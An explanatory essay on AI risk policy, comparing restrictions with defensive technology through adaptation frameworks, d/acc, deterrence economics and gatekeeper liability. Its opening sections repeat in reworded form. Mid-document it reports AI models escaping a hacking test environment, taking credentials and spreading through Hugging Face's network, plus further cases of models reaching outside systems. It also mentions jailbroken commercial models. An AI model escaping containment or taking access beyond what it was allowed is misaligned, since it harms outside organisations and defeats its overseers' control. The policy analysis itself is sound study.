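# Defensive technology and rules as protection against AI risk

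## What is the difference between restricting AI and defending against its misuse?

Societies have two broad ways of handling a dangerous technology. They can limit who builds, holds or uses it, and they can prepare the places where someone might misuse it, so that the misuse fails or does little damage. With artificial intelligence (AI), the limits include export bans, licences, company policies on who may buy access, and training chatbots to refuse dangerous requests. The preparations are spread across more fields, and many don't resemble AI policy. They include repairing software, filtering the air in buildings, and signing photographs so that viewers can check their origin.

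In this debate, a rule is any requirement, legal or voluntary, on what people or organisations do. A restriction is a rule that limits who may build, hold, publish or use a capability. A defence is a technology or practice that makes an attack fail or do less damage, whoever attempts it. Resilience is the ability to absorb a harm and recover from it.

Suppose a criminal gang uses an AI model to break into a hospital's network. The model writes emails that appear to come from the hospital's IT desk, and a nurse types her password into a fake login page. After using the model to find an unpatched flaw in the server that holds the patient records, the gang encrypts them and demands money for the key.

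A restriction would have applied months earlier, at the company that built the model. The company might have trained the model to refuse such work, or a government might have barred the release of a model so good at intrusion. A ban on the act, in this case the ordinary criminal law against hacking, could have deterred the gang's members while they were deciding whether the money was worth the risk of prison. A defence would have operated inside the hospital. If staff had logged in with a physical security key, the gang could not have got in with the nurse's password alone, and repairing the server would have removed the flaw. A recovery plan would have mattered only once the gang was in, and could have included copies of the records on a disconnected machine and staff who had practised working on paper.

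A criminal gang can get around a restriction on AI by using a model from a company or country that doesn't impose one, and it can disregard criminal law if it lives where no police force will pursue it. Security keys work the same way whatever model the gang uses and wherever it lives, but they protect only the hospitals that buy them. A restriction that held would also protect hospitals without them.

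The hospital example is hypothetical, but The Wall Street Journal's *AI Can Help Defend Against Cyberattacks* (2026) describes a real espionage campaign in which AI carried out much of the attack autonomously. The AI company Anthropic used AI to detect and stop it, though in this case the attackers were faster.

### The chain from capability to harm

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, set out the most useful map of where these measures sit. They divide the path to harm into five steps. Someone develops a capability. It spreads to users, which they call diffusion. Somebody uses it in a way that could cause harm. The use succeeds in some first, immediate way (the "initial harm"), and the initial harm then leads to wider damage, the impact. Each step gives society a place to intervene just before it. Applied to the hospital, the chain looks like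 this:

| Step | In the hospital case | What could intervene just before it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Development | A company trains a model that can find and exploit software flaws | The company leaves out the capability, or trains the model to refuse |
| Diffusion | The gang gets access to the model | The company releases it in stages, or only through its own servers |
| Use | The gang aims the model at the hospital | Avoidance: the hospital keeps staff contact details off the web; police make prosecution likely |
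| Initial harm | The gang gets into the records | Defence: security keys, staff training, repaired software |
| Impact | Cancelled operations, possibly deaths | Remedy: copies of the records, backup power, rehearsed plans |

Bernardi and colleagues call the measures in the top two rows capability-modifying, because they change which AI systems exist and who has them. The other three rows are adaptation: they take the spread of the capability as given and reduce the damage that follows. The authors borrow the split from climate policy, where mitigation cuts emissions and adaptation adjusts society to the warming that happens anyway. (They cite an OECD estimate that adaptation gets 27% of climate finance.)

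The paper's running example is a criminal who uses AI to write tailored phishing emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer. Avoidance makes the attempt harder or less attractive, for instance by hiding employees' names and addresses. Defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed. The firm might let only a handful of people open the sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval. Remedy limits the value of a successful attempt. The firm could keep some false documents on its servers, so that a foreign government that buys the stolen files can't be sure which to believe.

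Bernardi and colleagues classify punishment as avoidance, even though courts act after a crime, because the threat of punishment can deter people from committing one. It deters only those who expect to be caught and care about the penalty.

Adaptation and defensive technology are different, though easily confused. The five-step chain sorts measures by when they act, not by whether they work through law or engineering, so criminal law counts as adaptation. So does a legal limit on automating high-stakes decisions, which Bernardi and colleagues suggest as a way to avoid losing control of society to AI decision-makers. A case for adaptation is therefore partly a case for more rules, and the narrower claim that society must rely on defensive technology needs its own arguments. The chain also doesn't show how well any of these measures work. Bernardi and colleagues list them as an aid to brainstorming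 and make no claims about their merits.

They argue that capability-modifying measures will become less effective over time. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost at least $4.6 million in computing, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, on one estimate they cite, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computation than GPT-3. A restriction on everything above a fixed level of capability must therefore cover more and smaller developers each year, perhaps eventually including private individuals, which they think would be impractical and undesirable. They add that such measures also block beneficial uses. For example, removing virology knowledge from a model may hinder a would-be bioterrorist, but it also hinders students and scientists who work on disease.

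Bernardi and colleagues define "resilience" more broadly than recovery, as a society's capacity to keep adapting by spotting risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and checking whether they worked. The word has no settled meaning in this literature. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), which tries to find measurable indicators of resilience, notes a tension between coping (keeping the existing system going) and changing the system. Backup power for a hospital is an example of coping, while moving a whole health service off passwords is closer to changing the system.

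### Frontier models and published weights

How much a restriction can control depends a good deal on who has a copy of the model. A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, and anyone with the file and enough computing hardware can run it. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. A model can be both, since the first term refers to capability and the second to access.

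When a company keeps a model's weights on its own servers, customers use the model by sending requests to the company. The company can log the requests, block some of them, close an account or withdraw the model. Users find phrasings that get past the safeguards ("jailbreaks"), but the company can respond to each one as it learns of it.

Publishing the weights ends that arrangement. Each download is a complete working copy that runs without contact with the publisher. The publisher can take down the original page, and a court can order websites to stop hosting the file, but neither step removes the copies people have already downloaded, and any one of those can be used to make more. Anyone who has the file can also try to remove its safeguards, and Bernardi and colleagues cite research showing that small teams can do this cheaply. Some measures are harder to undo, including "unlearning",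 which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from the model.

A model's weights can also become public without the company intending it. Meta offered its Llama model to researchers on request, and the weights were on the open internet a week later.

Open weights can still be worthwhile. Bernardi and colleagues list benefits, including outside scrutiny of models and less concentration of power in a few firms, alongside harms that have already happened, such as fake sexual images of real people. They argue that without adaptation, the main way to prevent the harms is to restrict openness, and that a better-prepared society could accept more openness. They also see an opportunity for defenders, because widely available models may lag behind the most advanced ones. If defenders get the best systems first, they can find and repair software flaws before attackers have a model able to exploit them.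 The policy researcher Helen Toner calls this lag an adaptation buffer.

### Choosing the order of inventions

The idea of speeding up protective technology is much older than AI. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* traces it to the Mohists of China's Warring States period. They tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours, and also spread knowledge of how to defend a besieged city, to make aggressive war impractical.

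The modern version comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). In a world of many independent powers and patchy surveillance, he argued, no ban on a commercially attractive technology will be fully effective, at least if the technology needs no rare materials or large factories. A ban on ozone-destroying chemicals can still work despite some cheating, but a single breach of a ban on machines that copy themselves in the wild could destroy humanity. People can influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order, so Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, above all those that reduce the hazards of others. In biology, this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

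Slowing things down was half of the proposal from the start. Bostrom considered a case in which destructive self-replicating machines are much easier to build than any protection against them. He concluded that states would have to stop the technology from spreading, by force if persuasion failed, until the protection was in place. This is a drastic restriction, meant to allow time to build a defence.

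*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a principle for research funders and regulators. It distinguishes four kinds of technology. A coal-fired power station, for example, is a risk-increasing technology. Equipment that captures its carbon is a safety technology because it modifies the station itself. A sea wall is a defensive technology because it lowers the risk without changing the station. Solar panels are a substitute because they provide similar benefits with less risk.

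For AI, the distinction between safety and defensive technology matters most. Training a model to refuse requests for malicious code is a safety technology in this sense, and it protects people only as long as whoever holds the model leaves that training in place. Repaired software in a hospital is a defensive technology, which the person running the model does not control.

The principle requires someone to foresee what a technology will do and to have some influence over when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are "sometimes viable", and the record of forecasting suggests caution about claiming more. In 2002, Bostrom listed superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) among the technologies worth hastening, because it would help with other dangers and its own would have to be faced sooner or later. Twenty years later, Sandbrink and colleagues named AI as a source of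 the risks that their approach might reduce. They renamed the approach *Risk-sensitive innovation* in the journal version (2024).

### Buterin's d/acc

The idea reached a much larger audience through Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) answered enthusiasts who wanted technology as a whole to advance faster. He shared much of their optimism but argued that the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that the profit motive alone will not push technology in the right direction. He called his alternative "d/acc", for defensive acceleration, but the "d" also stands for decentralised, democratic and differential.

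Buterin sorts defensive technology first into the world of atoms and the world of bits. He divides the world of atoms by scale. At the large scale, he cares less about missile shields than about infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains break, such as the Starlink satellite service, which kept Ukraine connected during the war. At the small scale, the threat is mostly disease, and the defences are cleaner indoor air, quick tests, early detection of outbreaks, and vaccines that many places can make. He divides the world of bits by how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. He calls protection cyber defence when everyone agrees, as when someone empties your digital wallet, and info defence when they don't, as when someone posts a misleading claim about a politician. One info defence tool he likes is Community Notes, the system on Twitter that attaches a correction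 to a post when users from across the political spectrum rate the correction as helpful.

Buterin argues that defences should be decentralised, although a government or a single company could presumably build many of them faster. His first reason is political: where defence is easy, people have less need of a powerful protector, and freer forms of government survive. He contrasts mountainous Switzerland with the Eurasian steppe, which is hard to defend. His second reason is that he distrusts plans that give a small group "extreme and opaque power" and rely on the hope that it will be used well. In each of nine small polls he ran on social media, a majority preferred delaying advanced AI by a decade to letting any one body monopolise it. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, added that central authorities are often a source of danger themselves. He wrote that governments funded risky virus research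 that may have caused the Covid pandemic, and that safety laws tend to exempt the military.

The geographical evidence is suggestive at best, since many mountainous countries have had despotic governments, and self-selected polls are a poor measure of public opinion. The worry about central control seems to me the strongest of the three arguments, because it rests on the observation that whoever controls a central defence can also misuse it or make mistakes with it, rather than on a theory of history.

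## What is the difference between restricting AI and defending against its misuse?

Societies can handle a dangerous technology in two broad ways: restricting who builds, holds or uses it, and protecting possible targets so that misuse fails or does little damage. For artificial intelligence (AI), restrictions include export bans, licences, company policies on who may buy access, and the training that makes a chatbot refuse dangerous requests. Defences are spread across more fields, and many look nothing like AI policy, such as repairing software, filtering the air in buildings, and digitally signing photographs so that viewers can check their origin.

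A rule is any requirement, legal or voluntary, on what people or organisations do. A restriction is a rule that limits who may build, hold, publish or use a capability. A defence is a technology or practice that makes an attack fail or do less damage, whoever attempts it. Resilience is the ability to absorb harm and recover from it.

Suppose a criminal gang uses an AI model to break into a hospital's network. The model writes emails that look like they come from the hospital's IT desk, and a nurse types her password into a fake login page. The model then finds an unpatched flaw in the server that holds the patient records, and the gang encrypts the records and demands money for the key.

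Suppose a gang used an AI model to break into a hospital's network, with the help of a nurse's password and a flaw in a server. A restriction on AI would have applied months earlier, at the company that built the model. The company might have trained the model to refuse to help with hacking, or a government might have barred the release of a model so good at it. The criminal law against hacking, which bans the act itself, could have deterred the gang's members while they were deciding whether the money was worth the risk of prison. A defence would have been put in place inside the hospital. If staff had logged in with a physical security key, the gang could not have got in with the nurse's password alone, and repairing the server would have removed the flaw. A recovery plan, such as keeping copies of the records on a disconnected machine and having staff practise working on paper, would have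 mattered only once the gang was in.

A criminal gang can get around a restriction on an AI model by using one from a company or country that has no such restriction, and it can ignore the criminal law if it lives where no police force will pursue it. A hospital's security keys work the same way against any gang, but they protect only that hospital. Another hospital across town without the keys remains exposed, whereas a restriction that held would protect both.

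The hospital is an illustration, but AI has been used in real attacks. The Wall Street Journal's *AI Can Help Defend Against Cyberattacks* (2026) describes an espionage campaign in which AI carried out much of the attack autonomously. The AI company Anthropic used AI to detect and stop it, though in this case the attackers were faster.

### The chain from capability to harm

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, give a useful map of where these measures sit. They divide the path to harm into five steps. Someone develops a capability. It spreads to users, which they call diffusion. Somebody uses it in a way that could cause harm. The use succeeds in some first, immediate way (the "initial harm"), and this leads to wider damage, the impact. Society can intervene just before each step. For the hospital, the chain looks like this:

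| Step | In the hospital case | What could intervene just before it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Development | A company trains a model that can find and exploit software flaws | The company leaves out the capability, or trains the model to refuse |
| Diffusion | The gang gets access to the model | The company releases it in stages, or only through its own servers |
| Use | The gang aims the model at the hospital | Avoidance: the hospital keeps staff contact details off the web; police make prosecution likely |
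| Initial harm | The gang gets into the records | Defence: security keys, staff training, repaired software |
| Impact | Cancelled operations, possibly deaths | Remedy: copies of the records, backup power, rehearsed plans |

Measures against development and diffusion are "capability-modifying", because they change which AI systems exist and who has them. Avoidance, defence and remedy are adaptation: they take the spread of the capability as given and reduce the damage that follows. The authors compare this to climate policy, where mitigation cuts emissions and adaptation adjusts society to the warming that happens anyway. (They cite an OECD estimate that adaptation gets 27% of climate finance.)

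Their running example is a criminal who uses AI to write tailored phishing emails to a company's staff, perhaps at an arms manufacturer. Avoidance makes the attempt harder or less attractive, for instance by hiding employees' names and addresses. Defence lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds, so the firm might let only a few people open sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval. Remedy makes a successful attack less valuable. The firm could keep some false documents on its servers, so that a foreign government that buys the stolen files can't be sure which are real.

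Courts punish people after a crime, but Bernardi and colleagues put punishment under avoidance rather than at the end of this chain, because the threat of it can deter people from committing the crime. The threat doesn't deter someone who expects to get away with it.

Adaptation and defensive technology are different but easily confused. The chain sorts measures by when they act, regardless of whether they work through law or engineering. Criminal law is therefore adaptation, and so is a legal limit on automating high-stakes decisions, which the paper suggests as a way to avoid losing control of society to AI decision-makers. A case for adaptation is thus partly a case for more rules, and the narrower claim that protection must come from defensive technology needs separate arguments. The paper lists particular measures as an aid to brainstorming and makes no claims about their merits.

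They argue that capability-modifying measures will weaken with time, because a restriction on everything above a fixed level of capability must cover more and smaller developers, perhaps eventually private individuals, which they think is both impractical and undesirable. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost at least $4.6 million in computing; two years later the company Mosaic advertised the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, on one estimate they cite, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computation than GPT-3. Such measures can also hinder legitimate users. Removing virology from a model may hinder students and scientists who work on disease as well as a would-be bioterrorist.

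Their paper uses "resilience" to mean a society's capacity to keep adapting by spotting risks, choosing and carrying out responses, and checking whether they worked. This is broader than recovery, but the word has no settled meaning in this literature. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), a proposal for measuring resilience, notes a tension between coping, which keeps the existing system going, and changing the system. Backup power for a hospital is an example of coping, while moving a whole health service off passwords is closer to changing the system.

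### Frontier models and published weights

How far a restriction can reach depends a good deal on who holds the model. A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, and anyone with the file and enough computing hardware can run it. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. It can also be an open-weight model, which is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter.

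When a company keeps a model's weights on its own servers, customers use the model by sending requests to the company. The company can log the requests, block some of them, close an account or withdraw the model. Users do find phrasings that get past the safeguards ("jailbreaks"), but the company can respond to each one it learns of.

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses control over who can use it, because each download is a complete working copy that runs without any contact with the developer. The developer can take down the original page, and a court can order websites to stop hosting the file, but existing downloads remain, and anyone who has one can make more copies. The download includes the model's safeguards, but Bernardi and colleagues cite research showing that small teams with access to the weights can remove them cheaply. Some measures are harder to undo, such as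 "unlearning", which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from the model.

A model can also become public without the company intending it. Meta made its Llama model available to researchers on request, and the model leaked onto the internet a week later.

This doesn't make open weights a mistake. The same authors list real benefits, including outside scrutiny of models and less concentration of power in a few firms, alongside harms that have already happened, such as fake sexual images of real people. They argue that without adaptation, the main way to prevent the harms is to restrict openness, while a better-prepared society could allow more of it. They also see an opportunity for defenders because widely available models may lag behind the frontier. If defenders get the best systems first, they can find and repair software flaws before attackers have a model able to exploit them. The policy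 researcher Helen Toner calls this interval an adaptation buffer.

### Choosing the order of inventions

The idea of speeding up protective technology is much older than AI. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* traces it to the Mohists of China's Warring States period, who tried to talk rulers out of attacking other states and also spread knowledge of defensive warfare to make aggression impractical.

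The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its modern form in *Existential Risks* (2002). He argued that in a world of many independent powers and patchy surveillance, a fully effective ban on a technology would be extremely difficult, at least if the technology needs no rare materials or large factories. A ban on ozone-destroying chemicals can still work despite some cheating, but if the banned technology is a destructive machine that copies itself in the wild, a single breach could end humanity. Because people can influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order, he proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. In biology, this meant advancing vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long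 as possible.

Half of the original proposal was to slow dangerous technology down. Bostrom considered a case in which destructive self-replicating machines are much easier to build than any protection against them. He concluded that states would have to stop the technology from spreading, by force if persuasion failed, until the protection was in place. The purpose of this drastic restriction is to allow time to develop a defence.

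Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into a principle for research funders and regulators. They distinguish four kinds of technology. For example, a coal-fired power station is a risk-increasing technology. Equipment that captures its carbon is a safety technology, because it modifies the risky technology itself. A sea wall is a defensive technology, because it lowers the risk without changing the station. Solar panels are a substitute, because they give similar benefits with less risk.

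For AI, the most important distinction is between safety technology and defensive technology. Training a model to refuse requests for malicious code is a safety technology, and it protects people only as long as whoever has the model leaves that training in place. Repaired software in a hospital is a defensive technology, which the person running the model does not control.

The principle requires someone to foresee what a technology will do and to have some influence over when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are "sometimes viable", a claim that is modest and probably should be. In 2002 Bostrom put superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) among the technologies worth hastening, because it would help with other dangers and humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually. Twenty years later, Sandbrink and colleagues named AI as a source of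 the risks that their approach might reduce. The journal version (Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) has a new name, *Risk-sensitive innovation*.

### Defensive acceleration

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, recast the idea as a programme for people who build things. He was responding to enthusiasts who wanted all technology to advance faster. He shared much of their optimism but argued that the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that the profit motive alone will not lead to the right direction. He called his alternative "d/acc", for defensive acceleration, with the "d" also standing for decentralisation, democracy and differential.

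Buterin divides defensive technology into the world of atoms and the world of bits. He splits atoms by scale. At the large scale, he cares less about missile shields than about infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains break, such as the Starlink satellite service, which helped keep Ukraine connected during the war. At the small scale, the threat is mostly disease, and the defences are cleaner indoor air, quick tests, early detection of outbreaks, and vaccines that many places can make. He splits bits by how easily people can agree on who the attacker is. Cyber defence covers cases where everyone agrees, such as someone breaking into your digital wallet, and info defence covers cases where people often disagree, such as someone posting a misleading claim about a politician. One info defence tool he likes is Community Notes, which attaches a correction to a post on Twitter (now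 X) when users from across the political spectrum approve the correction.

Buterin wants the defences decentralised, partly for political reasons, although a government or a single company could presumably build some of them faster. He argues that where defence is easy, people have less need of a powerful protector, and freer forms of government survive. He cites Switzerland's mountains as an example and the Eurasian steppe as the opposite case. He also distrusts giving a small group "extreme and opaque power" and hoping for the best. In each of nine small polls he ran on social media, a majority preferred delaying advanced AI by a decade to letting any one body monopolise it. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, added that central authorities are often a source of danger themselves. He wrote that governments funded risky virus research that may have caused the Covid pandemic, and he expects any AI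 safety law to exempt the military of the country that passes it.

The geographic evidence is suggestive at best, since many mountainous countries have had despotic governments, and self-selected polls are weak evidence of public opinion. The worry about central control is stronger because it depends only on the observation that whoever runs a central defence can misuse it or make mistakes, and not on a theory of history.

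The objection that Buterin found most compelling came from the AI safety community. If AI with general human-level ability is three years away, and superintelligence three years after that, nobody has time to rebuild the world's software and ventilation, and someone must also slow the dangerous work. He took the point far enough to back legal liability for AI harms and, should that prove too weak, a means of pausing industrial-scale AI hardware. He regarded both as stopgaps, since whatever takes a supercomputer today will likely run on a laptop five years later, and defences are what the extra time is for. (The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also favour resilience, though they expect AI to change the world far more slowly.)

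Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, criticises a rival plan in which the more careful AI companies race to build the most dangerous systems first, then use their lead to make them safe. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), he argues that several laboratories following this plan would each see the others as a threat, and he prefers public access to model weights, combined with distributed defences, cryptographic checks and oversight across borders. He thinks open weights would put defensive tools in more hands. They would also give attackers the same model, so the proposal's success depends on the quality of the defences that accompany it.

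### Rules that produce defences

Many actual measures both restrict AI and defend against its misuse. When a company releases a model first to a few users and later to everyone, it restricts access, and it may do so to give software firms and hospitals time to prepare. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) presents a simple version of this idea in an economic model of how fast to scale up a new technology. In the model, a harmful technology can become harmless at a rate λ(l, t), where l is the scale of its use and t is time, and λ falls or stays level as l grows. Going slowly then has two benefits: society learns whether the technology is harmful, and has a better chance of fixing it while it is still small. The model assumes that harms are harder to fix at scale. This seems fair for software that millions of machines already run, but less obvious for harms that nobody bothers to fix until they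 are large.

Law can also produce a defence directly. For example, a government could require every hospital to use security keys and to patch its software within a set time. Like any rule, this can fail if hospitals ignore it or inspectors never come. But if hospitals comply, they gain a defence that doesn't depend on attackers obeying the law.

Buterin proposes something similar through the courts. Besides the users, suppliers and developers of AI, he would hold the owners or operators of equipment liable if an AI takes over that equipment, for example by hacking, while causing catastrophic harm. Owners and operators are more likely than an anonymous user to have the money to pay damages, and the threat of a lawsuit would give them a reason to secure their computers and laboratories. He warns against imposing liability everywhere, because fear of lawsuits keeps small innovators out, and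 he concedes that liability doesn't restrain militaries and others who are above the law.

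## Is it true that rules bind only those who comply?

Many writers go further than Buterin's concession about militaries, and complain that restrictions on AI miss the very people they most need to stop. In full, the argument runs:

- The most dangerous actors will not obey the restriction.
- They can get the capability without help from anyone who does obey it.
- The restriction weakens defenders, because defenders do obey it.
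- Defence must therefore carry the burden of protection.

Societies keep laws against burglary even though burglars break them, so the fact that some people will disobey a rule is little reason to reject it. The argument therefore depends on the claims about supply and about defenders. Even if both are true, they show only that restrictions fail, and a defence might fail too.

### Saxe's case and its neighbours

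In June 2026 the Trump administration directed Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company took them offline to comply, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department reviewed the security concerns and lifted the restrictions on 30 June. The next day the security researcher Joshua Saxe published the main recent statement of the argument that cybersecurity rules bind only those who comply.

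Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that making a new AI capability public isn't obviously bad for safety. Attackers and defenders can use the same model to look for software flaws, and defenders can do so before they release the software. He expects defenders to gain more because they are more numerous, have far more computing hardware and control the systems under attack. They also have more room to improve, since a skilled and well-funded team can already break into any organisation by traditional methods. He notes that AI has been able to help with phishing and similar deception for a few years without transforming attackers' operations.

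He thinks restrictions cannot hold. He estimates that open-weight models are only a few months behind closed ones, which stay on a company's servers, and attackers can train the open-weight models further for attack. Attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, because dedicated teams watch for them and block them. Stopping the spread would take a degree of cooperation that the United States and China have not achieved on Taiwan, Iran or climate change. He therefore wants companies to offer their best cyber capabilities widely in closed models, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse. He also wants American companies to publish stronger open-weight models. This would help some attackers, but he thinks it would be worse for servers in democracies to run on models that Beijing indirectly controls.

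The point about room to improve applies more to elite teams than to unskilled criminals, who may be able to carry out some attacks for the first time with a capable model. The lack of a crisis by July 2026 is evidence only about the models that attackers had until then.

Other advocates differ mostly in how much they would leave to rules. Ondrejka (2026), in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, complains that "the rules bind one side" because American defenders work through procurement and audits while attackers use stolen accounts and leaked models. He discloses that his company sells AI software to military commands. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, object that limiting what AI companies may release burdens the makers of tools rather than the people who misuse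 them. They favour resilience, as they did in *AI as Normal Technology*, but accept that restricting access might help in the short run.

The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* goes further and opposes treaties as well as domestic limits, arguing that "Unilateral disarmament does not work". A treaty is not unilateral, so this objection applies better to a proposed American ban on new AI computing power than to a pact with China. Nouri (2025) takes a moderate position in *To defend against malicious AI*, calling for defensive AI as a third pillar alongside export controls and company safeguards.

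### Four kinds of non-compliance

The people and organizations that don't comply with rules have little in common. Criminals know the law and break it for money. Foreign states and developers often break no rule, because the rule doesn't apply where they work or nobody can enforce it there. Some firms accept a rule in public and cheat in private. Some people are willing to comply but careless.

An incident from July 2026 shows why the differences matter. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found that an autonomous AI system had entered its network through a malicious dataset, taken credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. Ondrejka recounts that five days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, OpenAI confirmed that its own models were responsible. They had escaped a test environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking ability with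 safety limits loosened. Ondrejka adds that Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three more cases in which models had reached outside systems, and that two of the affected organisations hadn't noticed.

The Hugging Face breach is good evidence that defenders need better tools. Several advocates use it to argue that rules hamper defenders while leaving attackers unrestrained. But the intruder was a model being tested by an identifiable company, and a rule on containing models during such tests could have applied to that company. The breach therefore suggests that rules can sometimes reach the source of an attack.

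Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases. A firm can break a rule on internal use without any customer knowing, so enforcing the rule requires inspectors or employees willing to report what they see. But a firm, unlike most ransomware gangs, has money to lose and managers whom a court can summon.

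### When punishment deters

The economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of why people break laws in *Crime and Punishment* (1968, reprinted 1974). He takes disobedience for granted and asks how much it is worth spending to reduce it. In his model a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Let Y be the income from the offence, p the probability of conviction, f the punishment expressed in money, and U the person's utility function. The expected utility of the offence is then

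EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

For someone indifferent to risk, an offence is worth Y − pf, where Y is the gain from the offence, p is the probability of punishment, f is the size of the penalty, and pf is the expected penalty. Raising either p or f lowers this value and so reduces the number of offences.

The same penalty can deter a firm but not a gang. Suppose a company can save $2 million by skipping a required safety test, with a 10% chance of conviction and a fine of $50 million. Its expected penalty is $5 million, so it does better to run the test. Now suppose a gang can make the same $2 million from a ransom, but lives where the chance of conviction is one in a thousand. A punishment equivalent to $50 million would cost the gang only $50,000 on average. To deter it, the punishment would have to be worth more than $2 billion, which no gang could pay. For a spy agency working on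 its own government's orders, the chance of conviction is close to zero, so the threat of prosecution makes little difference.

Becker cites studies of seven serious crimes across American states, in which the probability of conviction usually had a larger effect on crime than the size of the punishment. This is discouraging for efforts to deter AI misuse by anonymous foreigners, who are hard to convict, but more encouraging for rules on firms, because record-keeping and inspection directly raise the probability of conviction.

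Becker's model also implies that a rule can be worth having even if some people break it. In the model, society's loss is the damage from offences plus the cost of catching and punishing offenders, and this total is usually lowest when some offences go unpunished. A rule is worthwhile if it prevents enough harm to justify its cost. Laws can also be combined with private protection. In 1965, by his figures, American governments spent over $4 billion on police, criminal courts and prisons, and private parties spent about $2 billion on alarms, guards and other protection.

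### How a supplier's obedience constrains its customers

Deterrence requires the law to reach the offender, but a second strategy requires it to reach only someone whose help the offender needs. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) defines gatekeeper liability as liability on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it. The article treats this as part of a wider effort to enlist wrongdoers' associates, such as by holding accountants and lawyers responsible for their clients' frauds.

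Suppose the gang needs a powerful model to find flaws in a hospital's software, and only a few companies offer one. A law makes those companies liable if they sell access without checking who the buyer is. The expected penalty pf is tiny for the gang but large for a company with assets and a reputation, so the company checks identities, looks for signs of attack in the requests, and closes the gang's account. The gang loses access to the model even though it ignored the law and the police may never identify it. Spammers similarly depended on the banks that processed their customers' payments.

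*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes the same role for compute providers, the firms that rent out the hardware AI runs on. These firms can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, and how much computation the job uses, mostly from information they already have and without reading the customer's confidential data. They could keep records, verify that developers follow the rules, and help enforce them. This would affect a developer who ignores the rules but rents hardware, though not one who owns enough chips to avoid renting. The paper treats international adoption as essential, presumably because a customer could otherwise rent from a provider in another country.

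A gatekeeper is useful only if the law can reach it, if it can tell wrongdoers from honest customers, and if wrongdoers can't easily get the same thing elsewhere. Saxe's argument depends mostly on the last condition failing. But he also assumes that the first two can hold, because he expects attackers to avoid closed models for fear of the teams that monitor them. If so, a company's rules constrain even people who don't intend to follow any rules. He therefore argues against limiting who may use the best models, but his argument leaves room for duties on the companies that sell access. Similarly, the International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can’t Export-Control the Future* compares AI to malware rather than uranium and rejects reliance on hardware bans, but it recommends controls in cloud services and identity systems, which suppliers would have to apply.

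### Do attackers need law-abiding suppliers?

Many attackers do use commercial models. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, describes prompt logs (records of what users asked a model to do) that researchers at Cisco Talos, a security group, collected from attackers' computers. The attackers had used commercial tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini to write malicious software, run criminal campaigns and search for flaws. Google reported in February 2026 that Xanthorox, an underground service whose sellers claimed to run an independent model, relied on jailbroken commercial ones, so its customers may not have known that they were still using the big AI companies' models.

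Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse of its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026, including for hacking, fraud and biological misuse. CyberScoop's coverage lists a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates producing software exploits. So even some state-aligned attackers used a closed American model, although they might have had access to other models.

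This conflicts with Saxe's expectation that attackers will mostly stay away from closed models, but it doesn't show how many stay away. Attackers who run a model on their own machines leave no logs with a cloud company, and Cisco Talos could study only people who had left their records exposed. In June, Antipov (2026) reported in *Хакеры массово бойкотируют ChatGPT, Claude и Gemini* that hackers were boycotting ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini en masse, which would support Saxe. Both reports could be right if they describe different groups.

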